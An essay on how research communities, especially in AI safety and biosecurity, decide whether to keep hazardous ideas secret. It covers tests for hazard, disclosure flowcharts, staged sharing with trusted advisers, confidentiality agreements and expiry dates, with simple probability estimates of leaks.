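The researcher who came to oppose nearly all secrecy after seeing it in practice proposed four tests for calling an idea hazardous. Strong experimental evidence should show that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at large scale. Machine learning researchers shouldn't already know about it, and it should have no bearing on safety, so that publishing it would help only capabilities.

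These tests would clear most of the ideas that people guard for no good reason. But a new idea can't pass until someone has run a large experiment. A group that took the tests literally could publish the idea untested and leave the experiment to a company with far more computers. It would also have to publish an idea that helped safety slightly and capabilities enormously. A more careful group could keep an untested idea among colleagues for a few weeks while one of them tries it on a small system. It could also ask how much an idea helps safety instead of whether it helps at all.

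Writing such tests down may matter as much as choosing the right ones. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a forum post about research on biological risks, proposes an "infohazard manual" to reduce a self-reinforcing reluctance to talk. When nobody knows what is off limits, people presumably avoid the whole subject, and newcomers take their silence as a sign of danger. Even a fairly cautious manual would tell people what they may discuss. However, a commenter in Nonlinear's summary worried that people might follow a strict policy instead of thinking about the consequences of what they publish.

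The flowchart in the same summary moves from potency to counterfactual rarity. Aird and Shovelain, who devised it for the research group Convergence Analysis, suggest judging rarity by how much specialised knowledge an idea requires, how counterintuitive it is, and what incentives other people have to find and share it. One rule of thumb in Nonlinear's summary is that an idea you think of in a day, in a field where you have no expertise, is probably obvious to the experts. The same commenter pointed out that the experts may instead have agreed not to publicise it. Nonlinear also warns against assuming that an idea is common knowledge because you know it.

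If information is both potent and rare, the flowchart leads to a list of possible responses, ordered roughly from mild to drastic: publish anyway, think about the risks for longer, explain the idea in a way that discourages misuse, release only part of it, tell only some people, or drop the research. At the far end, a researcher might watch for others who are approaching the same discovery and warn them. The list adds options that the formula leaves out, since the formula compares only full publication with full secrecy. For example, a group that warns people about a weapon without describing how to make it may get most of the benefit of publishing at a small fraction of the risk.

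Aird and Shovelain also recommend using the flowchart for information that might do good. Nearly everyone knows that washing hands prevents disease, so giving people clean water probably achieves more than telling them again. Information about a new cure for cancer would be potent and rare, and doctors would need to hear it. People who check only for harm can easily overlook the benefits of sharing.

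Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, compares a dangerous idea to new software, which companies often give to a few users first in case it breaks something. He would start by telling three trusted people who reason well about the risk of human extinction. After they had worried about it together for a few days, he would gradually tell more people until it was clear either that the idea was safe or what to do about it. If 100 people each publish an idea that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent, so even a risk that feels negligible to each of them justifies a few days' delay.

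Asking three people makes a leak more likely. If each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all three do is 86 per cent. Friends may also share blind spots, so at least one adviser should know the technical field well enough to recognise an old idea. It helps to say beforehand whether you want advice or permission. If any of the three can stop the release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, they will block 14 per cent of good releases.

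### Agreeing terms before hearing a secret

*Can you keep this confidential?* suggests asking three things before anyone reveals anything: whether the other person can keep a secret, how they know, and what they mean by a secret. People seldom ask how someone knows, and its author had almost never heard anyone say how many secrets they had received and how many they had leaked. He admits that he leaked at least one important secret and didn't count the ones he kept. If someone has leaked two secrets out of ten, a group can estimate s at roughly 0.8 instead of guessing.

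The author also tries not to face the other person during this conversation, in case their expressions give something away. Most people will find that excessive, but the conversation takes only a few minutes. The other person may refuse, and *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* quotes Habryka as saying that he usually says no when people ask him for confidentiality in advance. After a refusal, the speaker can decide to say nothing, as Samin could have done if he had asked first.

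Agreeing on terms doesn't settle what to do if the listener later decides the secret is harmless. Suppose Priya tells Tom about an idea she fears will speed up AI development. Tom thinks it is nonsense and wants to post a rebuttal online.

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* argues that researchers shouldn't share information that is an "exfohazard" under someone else's model of AI risk, even if they consider it harmless themselves. An exfohazard is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous once many people know it. Safety researchers have very different models of how AI could cause a catastrophe. One of these models may be roughly right, but nobody can be sure which, and it probably looks ridiculous to most people who hold the others. If everyone leaks whatever they consider harmless, either the truly dangerous information leaks as well,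 or researchers stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

The policy needs an exception, because otherwise a stranger could stop you from talking about something you already know about, such as birds, by declaring it dangerous. You may speak freely if you already knew the information or later discovered it yourself. One reader wanted the restriction to last only as long as the discovery would have taken you, so if you would have made it a week later, you need only keep quiet for a week. Confiding in someone who follows this policy makes them little or no more likely to spread the idea.

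Another reader called the policy terrible because it seemed to forbid discussing Alice's research whenever Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous. Someone replied that only the fears of the person who told you count, and the post's author confirmed this. The critic accepted the correction and restated the policy more precisely, saying that if someone tells you something they consider dangerous, you tell nobody until the date you would have learned it without them. Another reader saw nothing new in the policy, since people should treat any secret that way. The author thought it still needed saying. People accept that a personal secret belongs to its owner, but they see danger as a fact about the world, so a listener who disagrees that something is dangerous may feel free to ignore the request.

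A serious drawback of the policy is that if Tom can't publish his rebuttal, everyone Priya has told may go on believing in a danger that doesn't exist. He also has to estimate when he would have thought of the idea himself, which is hard because most ideas seem obvious once somebody has explained them. Still, if Tom knowingly accepted the secret, he should keep it, because Priya might not have told him otherwise and he can still tell her privately why he thinks she is wrong. His obligation is weaker if she told him without asking first.

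They could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand that Tom may take the idea to an expert they both trust. Conjecture's policy similarly recommends that two organisations working on a joint project choose at least one person to settle disagreements about what to release.

### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date limits how long secrecy can do damage if it was a mistake. It also makes the secret easier to keep. If five people know a secret and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it in any given year, the chance that all five keep it is 77 per cent over one year but only 28 per cent over five.

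*Can knowledge hurt you?* takes computer security as a model. People who privately report a software flaw wait only a limited time for a fix before making it public, because an attacker may soon find the same flaw. A safety group can set a date for sharing a finding the same way, by asking what needs to happen first and how soon others are likely to discover it.

A group can also forget secrets that nobody reviews. In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy was replacing parts in its nuclear weapons and realised it no longer knew how to make a foam needed for thermonuclear warheads. Its records were inadequate, and the people who had made the foam had retired. According to a book described in Nonlinear's summary, the department spent nine years and $70 million inventing a substitute.

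For a secret like the weapon detail, the date should prompt a review instead of an automatic release, because a working method doesn't become safe with age. But each review is another chance to release the secret by mistake. Suppose one person reconsiders a dangerous secret every year, with a fresh 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly releasing it. Within ten years, the chance of release is 40 per cent, the same as when ten people can each publish it once. A group should therefore review its most dangerous secrets rarely and require several people to agree before releasing one.
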